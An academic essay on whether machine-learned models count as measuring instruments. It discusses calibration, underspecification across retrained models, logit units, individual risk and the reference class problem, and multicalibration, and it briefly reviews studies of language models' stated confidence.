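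A learned model resembles a black-box calibration with thousands of inputs, and Tal counts black-box calibration as calibration. In *Grey-box understanding in economics*, Boumans allows that economists can answer "how much" questions with black-box models. But in his later *The role of models in measurement outside the laboratory* (2013), he argues that measurement in such settings requires models to evaluate uncertainty, and that these models should represent the environment as well as the measurand. For the social sciences he recommends "grey-box" models, which consist of separate modules and are simpler than full white-box models.

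These two positions are compatible. A black box can produce a value for a household's wealth, and test data can show how far such values typically are from the survey score. But if call prices change, nobody can say how much wider the margin of error should be without some idea of how prices affect calling.

### Scores without a fixed unit

Fillmore-Patrick argues that measurement results must also let people compare the things measured. Suppose two people measure their heights with whatever object is nearest, and one gets ten objects and the other nine. They can't tell from these numbers who is taller. Fillmore-Patrick thinks the *logit model*, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, has the same defect when people treat its score as the amount of a hidden quantity. This matters for machine learning because many classifiers use the same formula as their last step.

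A logit model adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum to a probability with an S-shaped curve. The sum might represent a student's readiness for an exam, which has no natural unit. The formula therefore sets the unit by treating the variance of everything the inputs leave unexplained as π²/3, or about 3.29, whatever it really is. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

Suppose readiness equals study plus twice sleep plus chance. Study and sleep are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and chance has a variance of 3.29. A model with both inputs gives study a weight of 1. If the researchers leave out sleep, the unexplained variance rises to 3.29 + 4 = 7.29, but the formula still sets it to 3.29. The weight of study drops to roughly √(3.29 / 7.29) ≈ 0.67, although an hour of study helps the student as much as before.

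Fillmore-Patrick's conclusion that the logit model isn't an instrument for measuring hidden traits seems too strong, and it would also count against the Rasch model. When researchers apply one fitted model to two people, both scores are in the same unit, just as two people can compare heights if they use the same measuring stick. Test makers also link different tests by including some of the same questions in each. The argument is stronger against comparing scores from two separately trained models that nobody has linked.

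### When a prediction is enough

Many decisions don't require a measurement. A bank considering a loan wants to know whether the borrower will repay it, and in a few years its own records will show the answer. It can judge a model by how often the predictions come true, without asking whether the score measures a hidden quantity called "creditworthiness". Tal concedes that agreement with labels may be enough for low-stakes decisions such as shopping recommendations, though not for medical ones.

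Economists have a long tradition of judging models this way. Boumans describes Milton Friedman's view that a model's ability to predict matters, not how realistic it is. Friedman had some evidence for this, because very simple forecasting rules had outperformed large economic models, some with more than 400 equations. But he also wanted each model to state the cases it applies to, which is hard to do for a model that consists of unexplained correlations.

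Even the apartment model could help a city estimate its total floor area. Suppose the model is typically wrong by 150 square feet and the errors are independent. The average over 10,000 apartments would then typically be off by 150 / √10,000 = 1.5 square feet, provided that the city's apartments resemble those in the data. Averaging may also partly explain why the Rwandan predictions did so much better for districts than for individuals. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone in a district shares, such as the effect of a price cut.

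Togo's government used a model based on phone records to decide who would receive emergency cash during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022 Emily Aiken and colleagues reported that the model wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. A complete registry of households would have done better, but Togo didn't have one. The officials only needed the model to choose recipients better than the available alternatives, and debating whether its scores were measurements would have delayed the payments.

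This is a strong case for prediction, but Aiken and colleagues had to rely on surveys to identify who was poor before they could count how many poor people each method excluded. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays, but no later event reveals how poor a household was. Someone who judges a poverty model only by its predictions therefore still relies on other people's measurement of poverty and any errors in it.

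### Instruments that learn

Boge denies that simulations are measuring instruments and rejects the argument that calibration makes a model into one. Physicists reduce the error in a result by adjusting both their detectors and their models, but it doesn't follow that the two have the same function. In measuring the mass of the top quark, a heavy and very short-lived particle, physicists have to build smaller detector cells to reduce the effect of coarse ones. Fixing a problem in their simulation requires a better model, which doesn't change the detector's contact with the particles.

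In the Rwandan case, the phone network would be the closest thing to an instrument, the call records would be its indications, and the trained model would belong to the inference. Mussgnug could accept that description, because a measurement includes inference as well as an instrument. It is harder to meet Boge's requirement that the measured system cause the changes in the instrument. Calls cost money, so a person's wealth probably does affect how many they make. But phone records also reveal roughly where someone lives, and a model may give city residents higher outputs just because they are richer on average. If a farmer inherits money and stays on the farm, that part of the output won't change, so it works like the number of bathrooms.

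Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, calls trained models instruments but argues that they differ from traditional ones because part of the scientist's reasoning now happens inside them. The training data, the choice of model and the *loss function* (the formula for the mismatch that training reduces) all become part of the measuring procedure. Two instruments with the same specification can therefore embody different assumptions, which makes a failed replication harder to interpret. Users often can't check these assumptions. For example, computer scientists may develop a model for medical images that clinicians then adopt without access to all the training data or a systematic account of where it fails.

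Žliobaitė contrasts this with a classical picture in which instruments produce values and scientists then draw inferences from them. The contrast is too sharp, since even a bathroom scale's reading depends on an assumed strength of gravity. But the scale's manufacturer can state the value it assumed, and a user in the mountains can correct for the difference. Nobody wrote down the corresponding assumptions in a trained model, and its developers may not know them.

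Žliobaitė thinks this uncertainty affects both what counts as a measurement outcome and how far people should trust it. Methods for explaining a model's output don't necessarily help, because they typically show which input features influenced the result. A clinician might learn that an output depended on a dark patch in a scan and still not know whether the number is a valid measure of the disease. High scores on test data don't establish that validity either, and *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) concludes that reliable prediction alone is not enough when scientists use a trained model as a measuring instrument.

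## Do equally accurate models measure the same thing?

Suppose two weather stations estimate air temperature with trained models, and both models are typically about a degree off. The first model reads higher than the second on cold days and lower on hot days. Indrė Žliobaitė argues in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* that neither model then reliably measures temperature, because the result depends on which model is used. Fillmore-Patrick argues that a common type of model fails another requirement, that people must be able to compare the results. If they are right, a model can match its labels very well without being a measuring instrument.

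### Measurement stability

Žliobaitė calls a learned measurement *stable* if all acceptable versions of the model give the same value for the same object. Acceptable versions have the same measurand, so a model for ground temperature is not an acceptable version of a model for air temperature. They also have the same stated training procedure, but differ in details that the usual tests do not determine, such as the sample of training data or the random numbers that training starts from.

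In symbols, the condition is

*m*₁(*φ*₁(*o*), *c*) ≈ *m*₂(*φ*₂(*o*), *c*)

for every pair of acceptable models *m*₁ and *m*₂, every observed situation *o*, and every context *c*, such as a season or a hospital, in which the quantity keeps its meaning. *φ*₁(*o*) stands for the inputs that the first model takes from the situation. The two models may use different inputs, as a mercury thermometer and a thermocouple do, so only the outputs have to match. The sign ≈ means equal up to changes that lose nothing on the scale in question, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

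Two models can have equally low error and still differ from each other by an amount that changes from case to case. Suppose the air is at 10 °C on one day and 30 °C on another. Model A gives 11 and 29, and model B gives 9 and 31. Both are off by 1 °C each day, but A is 2 °C above B on the cold day and 2 °C below it on the hot day.

Probability calibration doesn't guarantee it either. For a model that states a range, it means that ranges with a stated 80% chance of containing the true value do contain it 80% of the time. This depends on the size of the errors and not on their direction. *Robustness* means that a model's output barely changes when someone slightly disturbs the input:

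*m*(*x*) ≈ *m*(*x* + *δ*)

This compares a model with itself, so two models can both pass while disagreeing with each other.

Low error limits disagreement, since two models that are both within 1 °C of the truth can't be more than 2 °C apart. Checking stability is therefore most useful when people need closer agreement than this guarantees, or when they use models where nobody can check the error.

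### A few tenths of a degree

Žliobaitė tested the idea on a public set of hourly air-quality readings. Two models each estimate temperature as a weighted sum of four inputs. Both use absolute and relative humidity. Model A adds readings from chemical sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and model B adds readings from sensors for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Žliobaitė fitted both to the first 60% of the records, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the rest. The published code drops every hour with a missing value, which leaves only about 800 hours from the spring of 2004, so the test data came just weeks after the training data.

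On the later data, the models had similar errors, and their stated ranges contained the true temperature about equally often. Their errors also grew at similar rates when Žliobaitė added noise to the inputs. But the difference between their outputs, which ran from about −0.3 to 0.4 °C, varied systematically with the true temperature. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* concludes that the outputs can't count as measurements of temperature.

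That conclusion seems too strong for this experiment. The mean squared errors were at most about 2 °C², or a typical error of about 1.4 °C. That error is several times the disagreement, so someone who needs the temperature to within a few degrees could use either model.

Under the international chemists' union (IUPAC) definition of *metrological compatibility of measurement results*, two results are compatible if they differ by less than a chosen multiple of the uncertainty of their difference. If each model has an uncertainty of 1.4 °C and the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is √(1.4² + 1.4²) ≈ 2.0 °C, so two results 0.4 °C apart are easily compatible.

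But these errors are probably far from independent, because the shared inputs nearly determine the temperature. Relative humidity is the water vapor in the air as a share of the most the air can hold, and that maximum rises with temperature. If a cubic meter of air contains 8.65 grams of vapor at a relative humidity of 50%, it could hold 17.3 grams, which is the limit at 20 °C. A weighted sum can only approximate this curved relationship, and both models probably make much the same mistakes in doing so. If their errors had a correlation of 0.99, the uncertainty of the difference would be

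1.4 × √(2 × (1 − 0.99)) ≈ 0.2 °C

With the usual multiple of 2, a gap of 0.4 would then be borderline. A metrologist couldn't dismiss the disagreement just because it is small compared with each model's error.

Part of the pattern may come from the shrinkage toward the average that affects any prediction of this kind. Suppose model A accounts for 92% of the variation in temperature and model B for 93%. On data like the training data, A's output rises by an average of 0.92 degrees for each degree of real warming, and B's by 0.93. Between 15 and 30 °C, the average gap between their outputs therefore changes by 0.15 °C, just because A is slightly less accurate than B.

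Alcohol and mercury thermometers disagreed by an amount that depended on the temperature, and physicists corrected for it. Žliobaitė says that people treat such disagreement in physical measurement as a failure of measurement, but these physicists didn't. Tal's consistency test likewise applies to corrected outcomes, and these two models' outputs are uncorrected. The data include real temperatures, so anyone could fit a correction for each model and check it in another season. If the corrected outputs still disagreed by more than their uncertainties allowed, the models would be inconsistent. The definition may even permit some of the disagreement. If A's output were a straight-line function of B's, the two would differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, although one could reply that both are supposed to be in Celsius.

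Agreement between the two models would not have proved much either. Without the chemical sensors, Žliobaitė's models would have been identical and agreed perfectly, but their predictions would have been no closer to the thermometer's readings. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* acknowledges that stable models can be inaccurate.

Stability is a more useful idea for quantities such as poverty, which no instrument measures directly. Suppose two models match a survey index equally well but rank the unsurveyed districts differently. Nobody can correct either model without a new survey, and the disagreement may be the only warning of an error.

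Whether a model's output counts as a measurement also depends on which versions of the model people accept, since the condition covers all accepted versions. Physicists, for example, can reject thermometers filled with water and still measure temperature. Žliobaitė wants researchers to state which variations they accept, train several versions, and prefer models with more stable outputs even if they are slightly less accurate. An unstable model may still be good for prediction or ranking.

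### Underspecification

The idea builds on *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Suppose each infected person stays infectious for *D* days on average and infects *β* others per day while almost everyone is still susceptible. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of *β* − 1/*D* per day, so early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.3 both when *β* = 0.8 and *D* = 2 and when *β* = 0.35 and *D* = 20. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but the epidemic peaks with about 8% of the population infected at once in the first and about 58% in the second. Someone who took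 the fitted *D* as a measurement of how long people stay infectious could get 2 days or 20, depending on where the fitting algorithm started. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

Larger models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Their average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on ordinary images was a poor guide to its score on the pixelated ones. Even on ordinary images, two classifiers disagreed 16% of the time.

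The team also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values. On photographs from a type of camera that the training data didn't include, accuracy varied more from model to model than it did on the standard test. The evidence comes from only 287 photographs, but a hospital with such a camera couldn't have used the standard test scores to pick the best model for it.

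Researchers often call this the *Rashomon effect*. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of one crime. Much recent work measures how often equally good models disagree. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a small number of retrained models can give nearly the same estimate as about 2 million models, provided researchers vary both the training data and the model's settings. The disagreement is sometimes mild. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found that similarly accurate models for prisoners in Catalonia agreed about individuals much more than in the theoretical worst case.

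Models can also agree for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) looks at pairs of models that make the same prediction but appear to rely on different inputs. For example, two poverty models might give a household the same score, one based on how many calls the household makes and the other on where it lives. If a cut in call prices led the household to make more calls, only the first score would change.

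Žliobaitė classifies the extra uncertainty of learned instruments as *epistemic*: it comes from incomplete knowledge of the measuring process rather than variation in the thing measured. A metrologist could add it as a row in the uncertainty budget. In the temperature experiment, a spread of 0.2 °C between versions would raise an uncertainty of 1.4 °C only to √(1.4² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.41 °C. For a retina model on a new camera, the spread might be one of the largest entries. But retrained versions usually share their labels, so their spread doesn't measure errors in the labels.

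### Is there a quantity behind a yes or no?

Fillmore-Patrick's argument is about the logit model, the standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes. Its score has two interpretations, which come from an early twentieth-century dispute between the statistician Karl Pearson and his former student George Udny Yule, also a statistician.

They disagreed about how to measure the association between two yes-or-no variables. Suppose that 90 of 100 vaccinated smallpox patients survive, but only 60 of 100 unvaccinated ones do. Yule worked with the odds. The odds of surviving are 90 to 10, or 9, for a vaccinated patient and 60 to 40, or 1.5, for an unvaccinated one, so their ratio is 6. Yule's measure *Q* converts this ratio to a number between −1 and 1:

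*Q* = (6 − 1) / (6 + 1) ≈ 0.71

Pearson assumed that each yes or no was a crude record of a continuous quantity. On this view, for example, a patient dies once the severity of the illness passes some threshold. If these hidden quantities follow bell curves, their estimated correlation is about 0.57 for these patients.

Yule objected that people who have died of smallpox are all equally dead, and called Pearson's assumption "unnecessary and unverifiable". Pearson replied that Yule was treating the names of classes as if they were real things. Fillmore-Patrick points out that Pearson never answered the objection that his assumption couldn't be verified. Even if a hidden quantity exists, the recorded deaths don't show how it is distributed.

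The same choice arises with a logit model that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend from the number of past convictions. Following Yule, researchers can treat the score as the log odds that someone with that record reoffends, and compare it with what released prisoners did. Following Pearson, they can treat it as representing a hidden tendency to reoffend. Fillmore-Patrick objects only to treating the score as a measurement of that hidden tendency.

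### Why the unit changes

The objection rests on what Fillmore-Patrick calls *comparability*, the condition that a procedure measures something only if its numbers preserve some relation among the things measured, such as which of two people is taller. The condition follows from the representational theory, but a defender of the model-based account can also accept it by making the comparison relative to background theory. JCGM uses *metrological comparability of measurement results* to mean something different, that the results are traceable to the same reference. Measurements of the distance to the Moon and the distance from Paris to London are comparable in this sense because both are traceable to the meter.

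On the hidden-quantity interpretation, a logit model with two inputs has the form

*Z* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + *ε*

where *Z* is the hidden quantity, the *x*'s are the inputs, the *β*'s are weights, and *ε* is everything the inputs leave unexplained. The outcome is a yes when *Z* is at least zero. Doubling every term on the right doubles *Z* but never changes whether it is above zero, so yes-or-no data can't reveal the size of the unit. This is why the formula has to set the unit itself, by fixing the variance of *ε* at π²/3.

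In the earlier example, readiness was study plus twice sleep plus chance. Leaving out sleep made the unit about 1.5 times as large, so the weight of study fell from 1 to about 0.67. In an ordinary linear model of exam points, leaving out sleep would not change the weight of study, because the data already come in points.

The unit can also differ between groups. If chance matters more at one school than at another, a model fitted at the first school has a larger unit.

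### How Rasch modelers keep the unit

The Rasch model is a kind of logit model, and its defenders noticed the problem with the unit long ago. Linacre and Wright (1989), in *The Length of a Logit*, explain that one unit, called a *logit*, always multiplies the odds of success by about 2.718. In that sense all logits are equal, but they don't always represent the same amount of ability. If judges rate performances more consistently, for example, the same two performances end up more logits apart. (Michell bases his objection to the scale on the same fact.)

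Linacre and Wright propose linking tests through shared elements. Suppose ten questions appear in two reading tests, and their difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.2 logits in the first test and 0.9 in the second. Multiplying the second test's results by 1.2 / 0.9 ≈ 1.33 puts both in the same unit, so a gap of 1.5 logits between two children on the second test equals a gap of 2.0 on the first. The testers then shift the zero point until the shared questions have the same average difficulty on both tests. They can check the result by plotting the questions' difficulties on the first test against their adjusted difficulties on the second. The points should lie close to the line where the two are equal.

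Fillmore-Patrick has shown that a logit model's formula doesn't provide a constant unit by itself, but people can keep the unit constant with shared questions, much as laboratories use gauge blocks.

Rescaling helps less when two classifiers use different inputs, because they may rank people differently as well as use different units. Suppose Ana's study time is 2 standard deviations above average and her sleep is 1 below, while Ben's study time and sleep are both 1 above. The model without sleep scores Ana higher, 1.34 to 0.67, but the model with sleep scores Ben higher, 3 to 0. Changing units can't reconcile these rankings, and at most one of them can be right about readiness.

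The two models' predicted probabilities are comparable even when their weights and scores aren't, because both refer to how often students pass. If an average student has an even chance of passing, the model without sleep gives Ana a 79% chance and the model with sleep gives her 50%. The first figure is the predicted pass rate for students who study as much as Ana, and the second is the rate for those who also sleep as little as she does. Averaging the second model's probabilities over everyone who studies as much as Ana gives about 77%, close to the first model's figure. The school can check both models by counting how many students in each group pass.

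Fillmore-Patrick allows that a logit model might measure this kind of probability, which depends on the available evidence. But a 50% chance of passing is a different quantity from readiness. If the examiners made the exam easier, Ana's chance of passing would go up, but she would know no more than before.

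## What does it mean to call a predicted probability calibrated?

The two models that gave Ana a 79% and a 50% chance of passing her exam could both be what statisticians call *calibrated*. In this sense of the word, a model is calibrated if, among all the cases with a predicted probability of *s*, the event happens in a share *s* of them:

*P*(*Y* = 1 | score = *s*) = *s*

*Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The condition has to hold for every score that occurs. A weather forecaster meets the condition if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on.

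Calibrating a probability has little in common with calibrating an instrument. A technician tests a caliper on blocks of known length, but nobody has a day with a known 30% chance of rain on which to test a forecaster. Each day is either wet or dry, so people can only check many forecasts together, by comparing the predicted probabilities with how often it rained.

### Reliability diagrams

A *reliability diagram* displays this check. It groups the forecasts into bands, such as 50–59% and 60–69%, and plots one point for each band, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of cases in which the event happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal, and points below it mean the forecasts were too high.

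Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, collected forecasts of this kind from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. They then had it try to settle them. After they excluded conjectures that were badly stated or already settled by someone else, 87 remained. The model settled 9 of these, whereas its stated chances implied that it would settle about 54.

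| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Every point lies far below the diagonal, although the last one represents a single conjecture. The model's own selection of the conjectures doesn't explain this gap. Calibration has to hold at each score separately, so a calibrated forecaster stays calibrated when someone keeps only its high-scoring predictions.

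The stated chances were still useful for ranking. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time. A mathematician could also correct the figures, reading "72%" as about 18%, much as a calibration curve corrects an alcohol thermometer, but would need to test that correction on new conjectures.

Other studies mostly find overconfidence too, but the amount varies. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 somewhat older models on several kinds of question and found that confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. Any forecaster whose confidence changes little with difficulty will show this pattern. Someone who is always 80% confident is overconfident on a test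 where they get 60% right and underconfident on one where they get 95% right.

Some models are underconfident. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), where models had to name the author of a text, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time but stated an average confidence of 17.5%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident on the same task, with 5% of its answers right and an average confidence of 43%. Whether a language model's confidence is calibrated therefore depends on the model and the task.

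### The Brier score

The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 0 or 1:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25. ChatGPT's forecasts about the conjectures scored 0.351. Forecasters have no reason to exaggerate under this rule, because someone who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 gets the best expected score by forecasting 0.7.

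The Brier score has three parts. Group together all the cases with the same forecast. Let *p*ₖ be the forecast in group *k*, *o*ₖ the share of that group in which the event happened, *w*ₖ the group's share of all cases, and *o* the share of all cases in which the event happened. Then

*B* = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

The calibration term, Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)², is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The *resolution* term, Σ *w*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)², is large when the forecasts separate cases where the event is common from cases where it is rare. It is subtracted because this separation lowers the error. The *base-rate* term, *o*(1 − *o*), depends only on how common the event is, so no forecaster can change it.

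If we treat each band of conjectures as a single forecast, the terms are roughly

0.27 − 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.35

Most of the error comes from poor calibration. Someone who gave every conjecture a 10% chance would have scored 0.09 without any idea which ones the model would settle.

A good Brier score doesn't imply good calibration, because the score also improves with resolution, meaning how well the stated probabilities separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 200 questions with four possible answers each. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. They call it the best calibrated, but it was consistently underconfident on all four types of question. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would be perfectly calibrated but have a worse Brier score, about 0.19.

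### Three calibrated scores for one person

Suppose a doctor follows 100 people for a year, and 20 of them fall ill. (To set chance aside, let each person stand for thousands.) Half have a family history of the illness, and half exercise:

| | Exercise | Don't exercise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family history | 3 ill of 25 | 12 ill of 25 | 15 ill of 50 |
| No family history | 2 ill of 25 | 3 ill of 25 | 5 ill of 50 |
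| Total | 5 ill of 50 | 15 ill of 50 | 20 ill of 100 |

A *flat score* gives everyone a risk of 0.2. A *family score* gives 0.3 to people with a family history and 0.1 to everyone else. An *exercise score* gives 0.1 to people who exercise and 0.3 to everyone else. The totals show that all three scores are perfectly calibrated. The flat score has no resolution, so its Brier score equals the base-rate term, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The family and exercise scores each have a resolution of 0.1² = 0.01, so each has a Brier score of 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15.

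Maria has a family history and exercises. The flat score puts her risk at 0.2, the family score at 0.3 and the exercise score at 0.1. We can't tell from calibration which is right, and we can't use the Brier score to choose between 0.3 and 0.1.

A score that used both features would give Maria 3/25 = 0.12. It would also be calibrated, and its Brier score of about 0.134 would make it the best predictor of the four. The doctor could not have worked out the 0.12 from the other scores, because with the same totals, anywhere from 0 to 5 of the 25 people like Maria could have fallen ill, a risk between 0 and 0.2. If the doctor also asked about smoking, the figure would change again.

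Each score is the correct rate of the illness in some group that includes Maria. If the measurand is the rate among people with a family history, its value is 0.3. "Maria's risk" doesn't specify a group, so it describes a measurand incompletely, like the length of a nylon part at an unspecified humidity. But specifying the humidity narrows the range of possible lengths, while one more fact about Maria could move her risk far outside the range of the earlier scores.

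### The reference class problem

Philosophers call Maria's case a *reference class problem*. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the data don't show which group is the right one for that person. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both seem reasonable, and they will usually differ.

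People often overlook the choice of group. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid thinks the figure came from a genetic testing company's website, which gave 87% as the highest risk for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Jolie presented it as her own risk and added that the risk is different for each woman.

Using everything known about the person leaves no frequency to count, because fewer people match as the list of characteristics grows, until only the person is left. The rate might stop changing before that point, at what Dawid calls the "deep" risk, but he sees little evidence that it does. Someone who knew enough about the thumb, the coin and the air might be able to predict even a coin toss with certainty.

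### Is there a true risk for one person?

Some philosophers think individual risks are real quantities. Karl Popper held that a set-up such as a coin toss has a *propensity*, a tendency of a certain strength to produce each result. This is plausible for a radioactive atom. Quantum theory gives the atom's chance of decaying within an hour, and physicists know of no further fact that would improve the forecast, but nobody has such a theory for heart attacks or crimes.

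*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows how little we can learn from outcomes about the probability of a single event. Suppose it rains on half of all days, in no pattern. Perhaps each day has a one-half chance of rain. Or perhaps God picked the wet days at random in advance, so that each day's chance is really 1 or 0. The weather records would look the same either way. A realist can reply that a quantity may exist even if nobody can measure it, but then it is hard to see how a risk score could measure it.

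Others hold that a risk exists only relative to a group or a body of information. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, write that "truly individual risks do not exist", because each choice of predictors puts the patient in a different group. The dependence of a probability on the chosen group is called the reference class problem, and it is usually raised against the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations have reference class problems too. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argues that a doctor who treats a patient's probability as a *credence*, or degree of belief, still has to decide which objective considerations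 should determine it.

Dawid describes how frequencies can constrain risks once people agree on the information. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated over all days but not on the odd-numbered days alone. Suppose two forecasters use the same information, and both remain calibrated on every subset of days that someone could pick out from that information in advance, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. Dawid proved that their forecasts must converge over time.

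This makes risk relative to information fairly objective, though only in the long run. The forecasters could change any finite number of their forecasts and still pass, so the theorem doesn't fix the risk for any single day. There is also no general method of computing forecasts that are certain to pass. Dawid concludes that a forecaster should state a personal probability and let others test the record. He says the forecasts shouldn't be judged by how close they are to objective individual risks, because no such risks exist.

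Individual risk might also be a useful fiction, much as Teller treats true values as an idealization. An insurer can set prices as if each customer had an individual risk, and if the model is calibrated, its estimate of the total payout will be about right. Roth and colleagues refer to true individual probabilities in their proofs, but allow that they might all be 0 or 1. The fiction is more of a problem when a parole board has to choose between 0.1 and 0.3 for one prisoner, because an accurate total doesn't help with that choice.

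The relative view seems best to me, because it explains why Maria's scores can all be correct and what each one measures. It also allows one score to be better than another for a given decision. More information about Maria is better as long as the doctor has seen enough people like her to estimate the rate. Dawid describes the same trade-off, in which forecasts based on detailed information could be sharper but are harder to get right, so a court might prefer a few simple characteristics set by law.

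### How far patients' scores vary

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, studied this problem with the records of about 3.9 million people in England. They started with the same risk factors as QRISK2, then built more detailed models. Family doctors used QRISK2 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease (mainly heart attacks and strokes), and guidelines recommended considering statins, which lower cholesterol, at a risk of 10% or more.

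Among women with a predicted risk of 9–10% in the simplest model, the middle 95% had predicted risks from 4.4% to 16.3% in the most detailed one. For men, the range was 4.6% to 15.8%. Yet the models scored almost the same on the usual test, which estimates the chance that, of two women, the one with the higher predicted risk falls ill sooner. That chance was 0.86 for the simplest model and 0.87 for the most detailed. The standard margin of error was also too narrow to reflect the differences between models, running on average from 9.1% to 9.9% for these women.

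The results combine two kinds of disagreement. Adding facts about the patient, such as migraine, anxiety and the number of recent prescriptions, was enough to spread the women's risks across a range from 7.7% to 16.1%. Here both models can be right, as with Maria's scores. The other disagreement came from the calendar year. Cardiovascular disease was becoming rarer by about 4% a year, so after ten years the rate is only 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66 of what it was. A model that ignores this trend will tend to give recent patients risks that are too high, which is poor calibration. Pate and colleagues estimated that the most detailed model would move 3.8 million people in England from above the 10% threshold to below it.

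Barreñada and colleagues built 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. They combined 594 ways of building a model with 100 random training samples, then applied every model to the same 100 patients. When only the sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates covered 0.22 on average with 400 training cases, and just 0.04 with 10,000. When the method, the definitions and the hospital varied too, it covered 0.39 even with 10,000 training cases. For one patient it covered 0.99, almost the whole scale. (The large training sets were synthetic, generated from real patients' records.)

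These models all used the same six predictors, so differences in patient information explain less of their disagreement than in the English study. Two models that give different probabilities for the same six values can both be right if one describes patients in Rome and the other patients in Leuven, but at most one can be right if both describe patients at the same hospital. Barreñada and colleagues still defend using such models, because decisions can be better on average even when the estimate for an individual patient is very uncertain. They want doctors to discuss that uncertainty with patients.

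### Calibration within many groups

A calibrated score can still be unfair to part of a group. Suppose the members of a poor community repay their loans 60% of the time, and a bank gives every one of them a score of 0.6. The score is calibrated for the community, but it hurts the members who are almost certain to repay. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stronger condition, *multicalibration*, which requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every group in a collection specified in advance. The groups may overlap.

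The exercise score fails this test if the collection includes people with a family history. Among them, it gives 0.1 to those who exercise, but 12% of those people fell ill. It gives 0.3 to those who don't exercise, and 48% of them fell ill. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe an algorithm that repeatedly finds such gaps and shifts the predictions to close them. Each correction lowers the squared error, so the process has to end. If the algorithm also checked people without a family history, the exercise score would become the score based on both features, and Maria would get 0.12.

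The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. There can be very many of these groups, but each must be large enough to estimate the rate. If smoking isn't among the characteristics that define the groups, the scores for smokers can be badly wrong. Two models can be multicalibrated for the same groups and still disagree about many individuals.

### Making two models agree

Roth and colleagues use disagreement between two models to find the next group to check. Their procedure collects the people for whom the predictions differ by more than a chosen amount *ε* and splits them into two sets by which model gives the higher prediction. Within each set, the models' average predictions are more than *ε* apart, so at least one average is wrong by more than *ε*/2. The procedure compares both averages with the observed rate in the set, corrects a model that is wrong, and repeats until the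 models differ by more than *ε* for less than a chosen share *α* of people.

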